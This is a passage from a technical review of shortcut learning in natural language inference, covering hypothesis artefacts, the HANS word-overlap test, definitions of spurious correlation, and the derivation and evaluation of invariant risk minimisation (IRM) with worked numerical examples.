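| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

DIIN's overall SNLI accuracy of 86.5% thus combines very different results on the two groups. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models depend heavily on artefacts in the hypothesis. All three models still score far above chance on the hard pairs, so they must also be using the premise.

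The accuracy gap between easy and hard pairs probably overstates somewhat how much models rely on the clues. A hypothesis that follows a familiar pattern may also be simpler to judge, so a model that ignored every artefact might still do better on the easy pairs. The hard pairs also contain clues. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) tested a baseline that ranks the hypotheses for each premise by how many word sequences they share with it, and labels the most similar one as entailment. It was more accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones. Selecting against hypothesis artefacts seems to have left a higher proportion of pairs that word overlap can solve.

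### HANS: a test built to separate the rules from inference

To test whether models rely on word overlap, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a dataset in which each of their three rules gives the right answer on only half of the examples that target it.

| Rule | Rule is right | Rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
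| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

Each rule has five sentence templates that support it and five that contradict it. Each of the 30 templates generates 1,000 examples, for 30,000 in all. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so that a model cannot reject a hypothesis because it describes something odd. Where a template needs a verb that takes a certain construction, they used only verbs that appear in that construction at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these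 sentences. A model's neutral and contradiction answers both count as non-entailment.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI: DAM, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads words in sequence; SPINN, which receives a parse tree of each sentence; and the smaller version of BERT. On examples where the rules are right, all four scored between 93% and 100%, with BERT at 95% for lexical overlap, 99% for subsequences and 98% for constituents. On examples where the rules are wrong, the models scored as follows.

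| Model | MultiNLI test set | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50%. BERT's accuracy also varied widely between templates, which its averages don't show. It was right on 39% of the examples that rearrange a conjunction, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" paired with "The presidents saw the tourists". It was right on none of the examples that swap subject and object.

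The failure could come from the models or from the data. SPINN did better on two of the rules, which suggests that the form of the input matters, since SPINN was trained on the same examples as DAM and ESIM. For BERT, the data seems to be the main cause. Earlier work had found that BERT does well at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT probably had this information but that training on MultiNLI did little to encourage its use for inference.

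McCoy and colleagues tested this by adding 30,000 new examples from the same templates to MultiNLI's training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed, going from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT might have memorised the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some templates withheld. Its accuracy on the withheld subject-object swaps rose from 0% to 100%. On withheld sentences such as "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor", paired with "The senator saw the actor", it rose from 1% to 93%.

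Passive sentences had the opposite result. The added data left out passives that entailed their hypotheses but kept those that did not. BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%, most likely because it had learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. The new examples had replaced one artefact with another. Transfer to a separate set of sentences with comparatives, such as "more nasty than", was also uneven. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

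### What a low score can prove

The models scored near 0% because they almost always gave the answer that the rules predict, whereas a model that found the sentences confusing would guess and get about half of them right. HANS is harder for people too, as crowd workers were right on 76% of a sample from it, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in earlier work. But unlike the models, they were about equally accurate on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

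It does not follow that a model labels every pair with high overlap as entailment. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with pairs from MultiNLI's own development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. These are accuracies on the non-entailed pairs:

| Model | HANS | High-overlap pairs from MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 56.2% | 93.6% |

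Joshi and colleagues point out that the non-entailed pairs in HANS both break the link between overlap and entailment and require knowledge of constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives and sentences that begin with "probably". A model can fail because it relies on overlap, because it has not learned the construction, or because it falls back on overlap when the construction is unfamiliar. Ignorance of grammar is an unlikely explanation for BERT's failure on subject-object swaps, given McCoy and colleagues' evidence about subjects and objects, but it may explain failures on some other templates.

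The high scores on MultiNLI's own pairs also do not rule out that the models rely on overlap. Up to a fifth of the hypothesis's words can be new in these pairs, and one of them may be a negation. A model can then get the right answer from other artefacts, as the 133 negation pairs illustrate. HANS therefore gives good evidence of how a model behaves on a certain kind of sentence, but its score is a poor estimate of how many ordinary errors come from overlap.

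### Which correlations count as spurious?

These tests assume that a model should not predict a label from negation or overlap alone. Researchers disagree about whether those correlations are therefore spurious. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, found two definitions in use. One calls a feature spurious if it does not causally affect the label, and the other calls a prediction rule spurious if it works for most examples but not in general. Negation is spurious only by the second definition, because it is often necessary for a contradiction but seldom sufficient.

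Gardner and colleagues take the stricter position that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, including the link between "amazing" and favourable film reviews. They argue that language understanding should be treated as what they call a competency problem, in which every label is equally likely given any single word and all the information lies in how words combine. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so the correlation reflects how people tend to write reviews, and a model's use of it is little evidence that the model understands them. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built only to sort reviews accurately should use the correlation.

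Eisenstein replies that hardly any natural text could meet this standard. In his artificial grammar, a review has a topic, a verb phrase such as "is" or "isn't", and an adjective. "Isn't" is uninformative about the verdict only if it appears equally often in favourable and unfavourable reviews. Half of all favourable reviews would have to take the form "the pizza isn't disappointing" for "delicious" to be uninformative too. A larger grammar adds more conditions of this kind.

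Eisenstein would instead focus on correlations between the label and features that do not affect it, such as reviewers tending to like pizza and dislike sushi. Another group of reviewers could easily have the opposite preferences, while the meaning of "delicious" is unlikely to change. This standard is more practical for cleaning data, but it does not cover the negation artefact in NLI, because negation does affect the label.

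Joshi and colleagues' distinction between necessary and sufficient features fits this case better. They call a feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient for the label, so a necessary feature can also be spurious. Word overlap is another such feature. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "doctor" with "guard" in the hypothesis reduces the overlap and makes the pair neutral.

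Joshi and colleagues also showed that balancing the training data has a different effect for necessary features than for irrelevant ones. They trained RoBERTa only on high-overlap pairs, with equal numbers of each label, so that overlap could not predict the answer. The model still did poorly on pairs with little overlap, especially entailments. When they divided the data by whether an irrelevant "!!" ended the hypothesis, a model trained on one group did about equally well on both. The results probably differ because the two overlap groups need different skills. Recognising that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place takes world knowledge, which pairs of nearly identical sentences seldom require. When a necessary feature defines the groups, unequal accuracy between them is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on an artefact.

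The choice of test should also depend on the kind of feature. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant and check that the prediction stays the same, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse the label. An invariance test is suitable for deleting "!!" but not for deleting "not", because a model that understood the sentence would often change its answer when "not" was removed.

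### Large language models

The early results on HANS still hold for BERT. *UNMASK* (2026) trained the model in the ordinary way three times and found average accuracies of 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the non-entailed examples for lexical overlap, subsequences and constituents. The standard deviation for lexical overlap was 9.8 points, slightly larger than the average, so a result from a single training run can be misleading.

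Newer models trained on MultiNLI do better but are still below chance on these examples. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA model and a Qwen model, both fine-tuned on a small part of MultiNLI, scored 39.2% and 45.1% on HANS's non-entailed pairs. Adding general natural-language guidance about the task to the training raised these scores to 47.5% and 50.3%. These figures are hard to compare with BERT's because the small training set contained fewer counterexamples but also gave the models less opportunity to learn MultiNLI's artefacts.

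Joshi and colleagues hoped that large language models could avoid the problem by learning a task from a prompt with a few examples, without training on a skewed dataset. The evidence supports this only in part. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that in MultiNLI the hypothesis tends to use more frequent wording than the premise when the pair is an entailment, and less frequent wording when it is not. This may be because workers replaced specific words with general ones. Large language models relied on this pattern even without fine-tuning on NLI data. Fine-tuning increased the reliance, and the fine-tuned models did poorly on pairs where frequency pointed to the wrong label. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) lists other features that bias language models towards a label. The models favour entailment when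 overlap is above 80% or the hypothesis is more than five words shorter than its premise, and neutral when overlap is below 20%.

A prompted model also does worse on hard pairs. Ignatev and colleagues gave GPT-4o images generated from SNLI premises, along with the written hypotheses, and asked it for the labels. GPT-4o and a RoBERTa model fine-tuned for NLI were both considerably less accurate on 285 hard hypotheses than on 276 easy ones. GPT-4o may have used clues in the hypotheses, but the images add a separate difficulty. In a related experiment with five images per premise, it recognised 96% of contradictions but only 37% of neutral pairs, so part of the gap could come from a different mix of labels in the two groups.

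All of these systems are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, which may handle HANS's short sentences easily. A high score would not show that the newer models had stopped using overlap, because McCoy and colleagues published the examples and templates in 2019, and those models may have been trained on them.

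## How invariant risk minimisation works

IRM keeps the training environments separate and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. The idea comes from statistical work on identifying the causes of a variable without running a controlled experiment for every candidate.

### Causes and invariance

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, started from a known property of causal models. The distribution of a variable $Y$ given all of its direct causes stays the same when other variables change, including the causes themselves, provided that nothing interferes with $Y$ directly. The distribution of $Y$ given one of its effects usually does change. In one of their examples, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in experiments that disabled other genes than in ordinary measurements. The difference was no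 longer significant when Peters and colleagues took account of the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, which makes the second gene a plausible cause of changes in the first.

Peters and colleagues used this property to search for the causes of $Y$. For each subset of the measured variables, their method tests whether one regression of $Y$ on that subset fits every environment, with the same coefficients and error distribution. Several subsets can pass. If the environments are identical, for instance, comparing them cannot rule out any subset. The method therefore keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passes, so it identifies few causes or none when the environments differ too little.

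Arjovsky and colleagues saw two obstacles to using this search in machine learning. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the variables must be plausible causes, but a single pixel is not one. Both obstacles also apply to text. The 768 entries of BERT's vector form about $10^{231}$ subsets, and an individual entry may not correspond to negation or any other recognisable feature. IRM therefore learns a representation instead of choosing among given variables.

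### A regression with one cause and one effect

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce the method with a small regression problem in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2$$

The three noise terms are independent and Gaussian with mean zero. $N_1$ and $N_Y$ have variance $\sigma^2$, and $N_2$ has variance 1. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The task is to predict $Y$ with linear regression. The table gives the best coefficients for each choice of variables and the mean squared errors that follow from the equations.

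| Variables used | Coefficients, $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Coefficients, $\sigma^2 = 20$ | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 and 40 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

$X_2$ is by far the better predictor because it is a copy of $Y$ with only a little noise, but its best weight depends on the environment. As $Y$ becomes noisier, $X_1$ becomes less informative relative to $X_2$, and the weight of $X_2$ in the joint regression rises from 10/11 to 20/21. The regression on $X_1$ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both environments. $X_2$ is much like a negation word that an SNLI worker wrote into the hypothesis because of the label.

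ERM on the pooled data gives $X_1$ a weight of 1/16 and $X_2$ a weight of 15/16. This works well as long as $X_2$ remains a close copy of $Y$. In a new environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$ where $X_2$ is always zero, the error of the ERM predictor rises to 18.8, while the regression on $X_1$ has an error of 10. If $X_2$ is always a million, which Arjovsky and colleagues also allow, the ERM predictions are off by more than 900,000.

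Minimising the larger of the two training errors would not help. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this amounts to minimising some weighted average of the training errors, and minimising any such average here gives $X_2$ a coefficient between 10/11 and 20/21. Requiring features to have the same distribution in both environments would rule out $X_1$, whose variance doubles. Even Peters and colleagues' test would reject $X_1$, because the errors of the correct regression have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. IRM needs a weaker requirement that $X_1$ can meet.

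### The definition and the IRM problem

That requirement concerns only the best classifier. A representation $\Phi$ elicits an invariant predictor $w \circ \Phi$ across a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ if one classifier $w$ is optimal in all of them:

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every } e \in \mathcal{E}$$

With the representation fixed, nobody could lower the risk in any environment by replacing the shared classifier with one made for that environment. For squared error and cross-entropy, the definition is equivalent to a condition on the data:

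$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h\big]$$

for any two environments and every value $h$ that occurs in both. If $Y$ is 1 for contradiction and 0 otherwise, each side is the probability of a contradiction among the pairs that the representation maps to $h$. A classifier has to treat all these pairs alike, and its cross-entropy is lowest when it gives exactly that probability. If the share of contradictions is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other, the best answers differ and no single classifier is optimal in both. The condition is nearly the definition of a stable feature, applied to whatever the network computes from the text.

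Invariance alone is not enough to make a predictor useful. A representation that maps every sentence pair to the same value satisfies the definition whenever the labels are equally common in all environments. IRM therefore looks for the lowest total risk among the predictors that satisfy it:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

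In the regression table, only two choices have the same coefficients in both environments. Using no variables gives a total error of 60, and using $X_1$ gives 30, so IRM selects $X_1$. It accepts a much larger training error than ERM in return for a rule that holds more widely. Lopez-Paz (2026), one of the inventors of IRM, defends this trade-off as a general principle in *Against All Likelihood*. He argues that a true account of how the data arose can have a higher training error than one based on spurious correlations, and that the truth of a statement should depend on whether it holds across relevant changes of environment rather than on its probability under one distribution.

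In the regression, the invariant predictor uses the cause of $Y$ and discards its effect. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that many classification tasks resemble this case because people choose a label after looking at the input, so the input causes the label. SNLI's workers instead started with a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it. Both the negation word and the conflict with the premise are therefore effects of the label, but only the conflict is a stable feature. For NLI, it is safer to think of IRM as a search for stable relations than as a search for causes. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) note in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that IRM can find stable relations even when the label produces the text, provided that the label proportions are the same in every environment.

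### From the IRM problem to IRMv1

The IRM problem has a separate minimisation for each environment nested inside the main one. Every change to $\Phi$ changes the best classifiers, so a program would have to find them all again before checking the constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues arrived at a practical version, IRMv1, in several steps.

They first replaced the constraint with a penalty:

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e)$$

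Here $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

The squared distance between $w$ and the environment's best classifier is an obvious choice for $\mathbb{D}$ but behaves badly even in the regression example. Let the representation be $(X_1, cX_2)$, where $c$ controls how much of $X_2$ the representation keeps, and let the classifier be $w = (1, 0)$. The invariant solution is $c = 0$, so a useful penalty should fall steadily as $c$ approaches zero. The middle column shows the squared distance in the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$.

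| $c$ | Squared distance to the best classifier | Squared violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance increases as $c$ approaches the correct value of 0, then drops to zero at $c = 0$. When $c$ is small but not zero, the best classifier compensates by giving the shrunken input the very large weight $10/(11c)$, which is far from the zero in $w$. At $c = 0$ the input is removed entirely, so the classifier has nothing to compensate for. Gradient-based training moves in the direction that reduces the penalty, so this penalty would push it away from the solution.

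The large numbers come from solving for the best classifier. For a linear regression, this classifier is the solution of the normal equations, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, where $\Phi$ is short for $\Phi(X^e)$. Solving them requires inverting a matrix, and inverting a nearly empty input means dividing by something close to zero. Arjovsky and colleagues avoided the inversion by measuring how badly the current $w$ violates the equations:

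$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \big\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y] \big\|^2$$

This is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal, and the last column of the table shows that it decreases smoothly towards $c = 0$. Apart from a constant factor, the expression inside the norm is the gradient of the squared error with respect to $w$, which measures how steeply the error changes as the classifier changes.

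The penalty can still be reduced without changing the model's predictions. Halving every number in the representation and doubling the classifier's weights leaves all predictions the same but cuts $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ to a quarter, and repeating this makes the penalty as small as one likes. Since the representation can compensate for a change in the classifier, one can fix the classifier at any non-zero value. Arjovsky and colleagues did this, which prevented the rescaling and left $\Phi$ as the only thing to train.

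They then showed that the fixed classifier can be a single number. For linear models with convex losses, a predictor with weights $v$ is invariant for some choice of representation exactly when $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ in every environment. This expression is the slope of the risk as one scales the whole predictor up or down. Checking it requires only one multiplier, $w$, which they set to 1. Because a slope exists for other losses as well, the same penalty can serve for cross-entropy and for nonlinear networks. The result is IRMv1:

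$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

$\Phi$ is now the entire model and outputs the logits directly. For NLI, $w$ multiplies all three logits. As Grunenwald and colleagues explain, $w$ is a dummy that training never updates. The program computes the gradient with respect to $w$ only to obtain the penalty, then adjusts the parameters of $\Phi$ to reduce the penalty.

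For classification, the penalty can be understood in terms of the model's confidence. Multiplying all the logits by a number slightly above 1 makes every prediction more confident. If this would lower the loss in one environment and raise it in another, the model is underconfident in the first and overconfident in the second. The penalty is zero only if no small change in confidence would lower the loss in any environment.

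In the regression example, this condition finds the right answer with only two environments. For a predictor $a_1X_1 + a_2X_2$, with $s = a_1 + a_2$, half the gradient of the squared error is

$$\sigma^2\big[s(s-1) + a_2(a_2-1)\big] + a_2^2$$

It can be zero for both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ only if the bracket and $a_2^2$ are both zero. Then $a_2 = 0$ and $a_1$ is either 0, which gives the empty predictor, or 1, which gives the regression on $X_1$. The regression on $X_1$ has the lower ordinary loss, so the method selects it.

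IRMv1 is an approximation of IRM. With $\lambda = 0$ it is ordinary ERM, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches a version of IRM that compares only linear classifiers. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) proves that every predictor that is invariant by the full definition is also invariant by this linear version, but that the linear version can also admit predictors that fail the full definition, which causes failures in some simple problems.

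The gradient computed from a batch of examples is noisy, and squaring it adds the variance of the noise, so the estimated penalty would look positive even for a perfectly invariant model. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the gradients from two separate random batches from the same environment. The noise in the two batches is independent, so on average the product equals the true squared gradient.

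### A numerical example for NLI

To see how the penalty can overturn ERM's choice, suppose that there are only two labels, contradiction and entailment, and that they are equally common. A model can use two features. The artefact points to contradiction if the hypothesis contains a negation word and to entailment otherwise. The stable feature comes from an imperfect comparison of the two sentences. An invented pair of environments has these figures:

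| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact agrees with the label | 80% | 90% |
| Best logit for the artefact | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| Stable feature agrees with the label | 75% | 75% |
| Best logit for the stable feature | 1.10 | 1.10 |

With two labels, the classifier needs only one logit, the log-odds of contradiction. If a feature is right with probability $p$, the best logit based on that feature alone has magnitude $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and is positive when the feature points to contradiction and negative otherwise. A classifier that sees only the artefact would need a magnitude of 1.39 in the environment where the artefact is right 80% of the time and 2.20 where it is right 90% of the time, so it cannot be optimal in both. The stable feature is right 75% of the time in both environments, so a classifier that uses only that feature is optimal in both with a magnitude of 1.10.

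Consider a predictor that uses one feature and outputs $a$ when the feature points to contradiction and $-a$ when it points to entailment. Write $\text{sigmoid}(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ for the probability that corresponds to the logit $a$. In an environment where the feature is right with probability $p$, the loss with the dummy multiplier is

$$R^e(w) = \log\big(1 + e^{wa}\big) - p\,wa$$

and its slope at $w = 1$ is

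$$\frac{dR^e}{dw}\bigg|_{w=1} = a\,\big(\text{sigmoid}(a) - p\big)$$

The slope is the size of the logit times the model's confidence minus its accuracy. The artefact predicts the correct label for 85% of the pooled pairs, so the best single logit for it is 1.73. With this logit, the model is 85% confident in both environments, which is 5 points too high in the first and 5 points too low in the second. The slopes are $1.73 \times 0.05 = 0.087$ and $-0.087$, and their squares add up to about 0.015. For the stable feature with $a = 1.10$, both slopes are zero.

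ERM would use both features. If their errors are independent given the label, the best logit on the pooled data is the sum of their individual logits. When both features point to contradiction, the logit is $1.73 + 1.10 = 2.83$ and the model is 94% confident. When the artefact points to contradiction and the stable feature to entailment, the logit is $1.73 - 1.10 \approx 0.64$ (calculated from unrounded values), so the model still predicts contradiction, with 65% confidence. The model follows the artefact whenever the features disagree, and the stable feature affects only its confidence. In an environment where the artefact agrees with 10% of the labels, this model would be right on 10% of the pairs, while a model that used only the stable feature would be right on 75%.

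The next table compares the IRMv1 objective for these three fixed predictors, adding up the losses and the squared slopes over the two environments.

| Predictor | Loss | Squared slopes | Objective, $\lambda = 10$ | Objective, $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact only | 0.845 | 0.0150 | 0.996 | 2.350 |
| Both features (ERM) | 0.709 | 0.0067 | 0.776 | 1.375 |
| Stable feature only | 1.125 | 0 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

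The stable predictor has the highest loss of the three. It beats the artefact-only predictor once $\lambda$ exceeds $(1.125 - 0.845)/0.015$, about 19. It beats the ERM predictor only once $\lambda$ exceeds about 62, because the ERM predictor has a lower loss and a smaller penalty than the artefact-only predictor.

These thresholds are specific to the predictors in the table, because the slope depends on the size of the logits. Halving the artefact predictor's logits to 0.87 would lower its threshold from 19 to about 4.6. The threshold would be highest, at 19.5, with logits of about 1.65. A value of $\lambda$ that works for one model can therefore be too small for another that makes the same decisions with different confidence. According to Kamath and colleagues, nobody has a principled method for choosing $\lambda$.

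Comparing three predictors also does not show whether another combination of the features would do better. Kamath and colleagues solved the problem with exactly these percentages for squared loss, considering every function of the two features. The solutions to both the full IRM problem and its linear form use only the stable feature. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, this predictor's loss is 0.375 in every environment. ERM's loss is 0.985 when the artefact agrees with only 10% of the labels, which is worse than the 0.5 from always predicting zero.

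### Training in two phases

With a penalty weight in the thousands or higher, the stable predictor clearly has the lowest objective of these predictors, but training might never reach it. A model that outputs a logit of zero for every pair has no penalty, since scaling zero changes nothing, and a network with a new output layer usually starts close to this point. To reach the stable predictor, the logit has to grow from 0 to 1.10. Halfway there, the squared slopes add up to about 0.008. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, that is a penalty of about 81, whereas reaching the stable predictor would lower the loss by only 0.26. Gradient descent would therefore keep the logit near zero.

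Practitioners therefore train in two phases. During a warm-up, $\lambda$ is small or zero and the model learns much as it would under ERM, building features that predict the label and giving them substantial logits. Then $\lambda$ jumps to a very large value for the rest of training, and the penalty reduces the weight of features whose relation to the label differs between environments. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reimplementation, describes this abrupt jump in the original code. Its notes also report that stable training settings were hard to find, and conclude that the important thing is to start with what is effectively ERM.

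Arjovsky and colleagues also published a short program without a warm-up for the regression example. It multiplies the ordinary loss by 0.00001 and adds the full penalty, which is equivalent to using a $\lambda$ of 100,000 from the first step. Shrinking the loss instead of enlarging the penalty gives the same solutions but keeps the updates manageable. The program probably works without a warm-up because all its weights start at 1, well away from the empty predictor.

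The second phase has no guaranteed outcome either. The objective is not convex, so training can reach different solutions depending on where it starts. It may remove the artefact, or it may shrink all the logits and lose the stable feature as well. The choice of warm-up length and jump size can therefore decide whether the method works.

### The original experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRM on eight larger versions of the regression problem, in which the causes and the effects each had ten dimensions. Some versions had hidden variables that influenced everything, and in some each input was a mixture of causes and effects. In most of the eight, IRM's estimates of the weights were orders of magnitude more accurate than ERM's. The method by Peters and colleagues rejected most of the inputs as causes, which kept the weights of the effects small but made the weights of the causes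 inaccurate.

The best-known test in "Invariant Risk Minimization", Colored MNIST, uses the same percentages as the two-feature NLI example, with colour as the artefact. The label is 0 for images of the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, except that a random 25% of the labels are flipped. Each image is red or green, and the colour matches the label after flipping 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test environment it matches only 10% of the time. Because of the flipped labels, a model using only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy.

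| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

ERM's accuracies are roughly what the two-feature calculation predicts, near 85% in training and 10% in the test environment. IRM's accuracy is almost 17 points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher in the test environment, even though IRM is given no information about which feature is spurious. It remains 6 points below a model trained without colour, so it has not removed the artefact completely. When Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the probability of the label against the model's logit, the curves for the environments were close together except at extreme logits. They suspected that too few examples had such logits for the penalty to detect the difference.

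The comparison favoured IRM. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for ERM arbitrarily, but tried random settings for IRM and kept the network with the best worst-case accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment. Test accuracy would not be available in a real application. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with random settings for both methods and squared loss, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But although IRM could find a good predictor on this task, the training data did not show which network it was. The IRM network that looked best on the training data did notably worse in the test environment than a model that always answers zero.

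### When the original paper guarantees generalisation

IRM enforces invariance only across the training environments, but the out-of-distribution goal is low error in all environments. Arjovsky and colleagues divide the problem in two. First, if a predictor has low error in the training environments and is invariant across all environments, standard results imply that its error is low in all of them. The second part is to establish when invariance across the training environments implies invariance across all environments.

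They prove that it does for a linear model of the data:

$$Y^e = Z_1^e \cdot \gamma + \varepsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e)$$

$Z_1$ contains the stable features and $Z_2$ the others. The weights $\gamma$ are the same in every environment, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$. $Z_2$ may correlate with both $Z_1$ and the noise, which makes it useful for ERM. The model's only input is $X$, a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and some linear map must be able to recover $Z_1$ from $X$. The setup doesn't require Gaussian data or environments that come from particular kinds of intervention, both of which Peters and colleagues assumed for their corresponding result.

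The training environments must also be numerous and different enough. Let $d$ be the number of inputs and $r$ the rank of the representation, which is the number of independent directions in the data that it keeps. The theorem requires more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments, whose statistics must not be redundant in a precise sense called linear general position. A representation that reduced BERT's 768 entries to a single direction would need more than 1,535 environments. One that kept 384 directions would need more than 386. Arjovsky and colleagues call this requirement pessimistic, and two environments were enough in their regression example and in Colored MNIST. For the two-feature problem, Kamath and colleagues prove that any two environments with different artefact strengths identify the same invariant predictors as all the possible environments together.

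The theorem does not cover Colored MNIST, because a label that flips at random is not a weighted sum of features plus independent noise, as Kamath and colleagues note. It also does not cover NLI with a network like BERT, which is not linear. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend the result to nonlinear models by assuming that each new environment removes some of the remaining false solutions, but they could not prove it. In a later comment on the paper, they called making the idea work at scale a thorny problem, though they thought it too early to give up.

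The proof also assumes that the environments already differ in the right way. Two random halves of SNLI would have the same distribution, so every feature would look invariant, including the negation artefact. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable produces differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation the method is supposed to find.

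## Splitting NLI data into environments

IRM can remove an artefact only if the artefact's relation to the label differs between training environments. NLI datasets rarely come divided into such environments, so anyone using IRM on them has to create the environments. Dranker and colleagues sorted the training pairs by how well the artefact predicts their labels, then mixed the sorted pairs in different proportions for each environment.

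### Artefact strength and prevalence

Suppose that environment $e$ contains $m$ aligned examples, on which the artefact points to the right label, $n$ misaligned examples, on which it points to a wrong one, and $k$ examples without the artefact. The artefact's strength $p_e$ and prevalence $\alpha_e$ are then

$$p_e = \frac{m}{m+n}, \qquad \alpha_e = \frac{m+n}{m+n+k}$$

The artefact's prevalence matters because examples without it provide no information about how $p_e$ differs between environments. In the two-feature example with strengths of 80% and 90%, every pair carried the artefact, and the squared slopes of the artefact-only predictor summed to 0.015. If only half of the pairs in each environment carried it, and the predictor output a logit of zero for the rest, each slope would halve and the sum would fall to a quarter of its value, about 0.004. The reduction in loss from using the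 artefact would only halve, so $\lambda$ would have to be twice as large for the penalty to outweigh it.

Researchers can add an artificial artefact, such as a marker word in front of the hypothesis, and set its strength by choosing how often the marker matches the label. A natural artefact is already part of the original text, so researchers can change its strength only by choosing which premise-hypothesis pairs to include.

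### Sorting the pairs with an artefact-only model

Dranker and colleagues first trained an artefact-only model. For hypothesis artefacts, they used a BERT model that received only the hypothesis. For overlap artefacts, they used a small network with a few numerical inputs, including the proportion of words the sentences have in common, whether the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words or a complete phrase from the premise, and the similarity of BERT's vectors for the two sentences. On test data, the hypothesis model was right 70% of the time and the overlap model only 48%.

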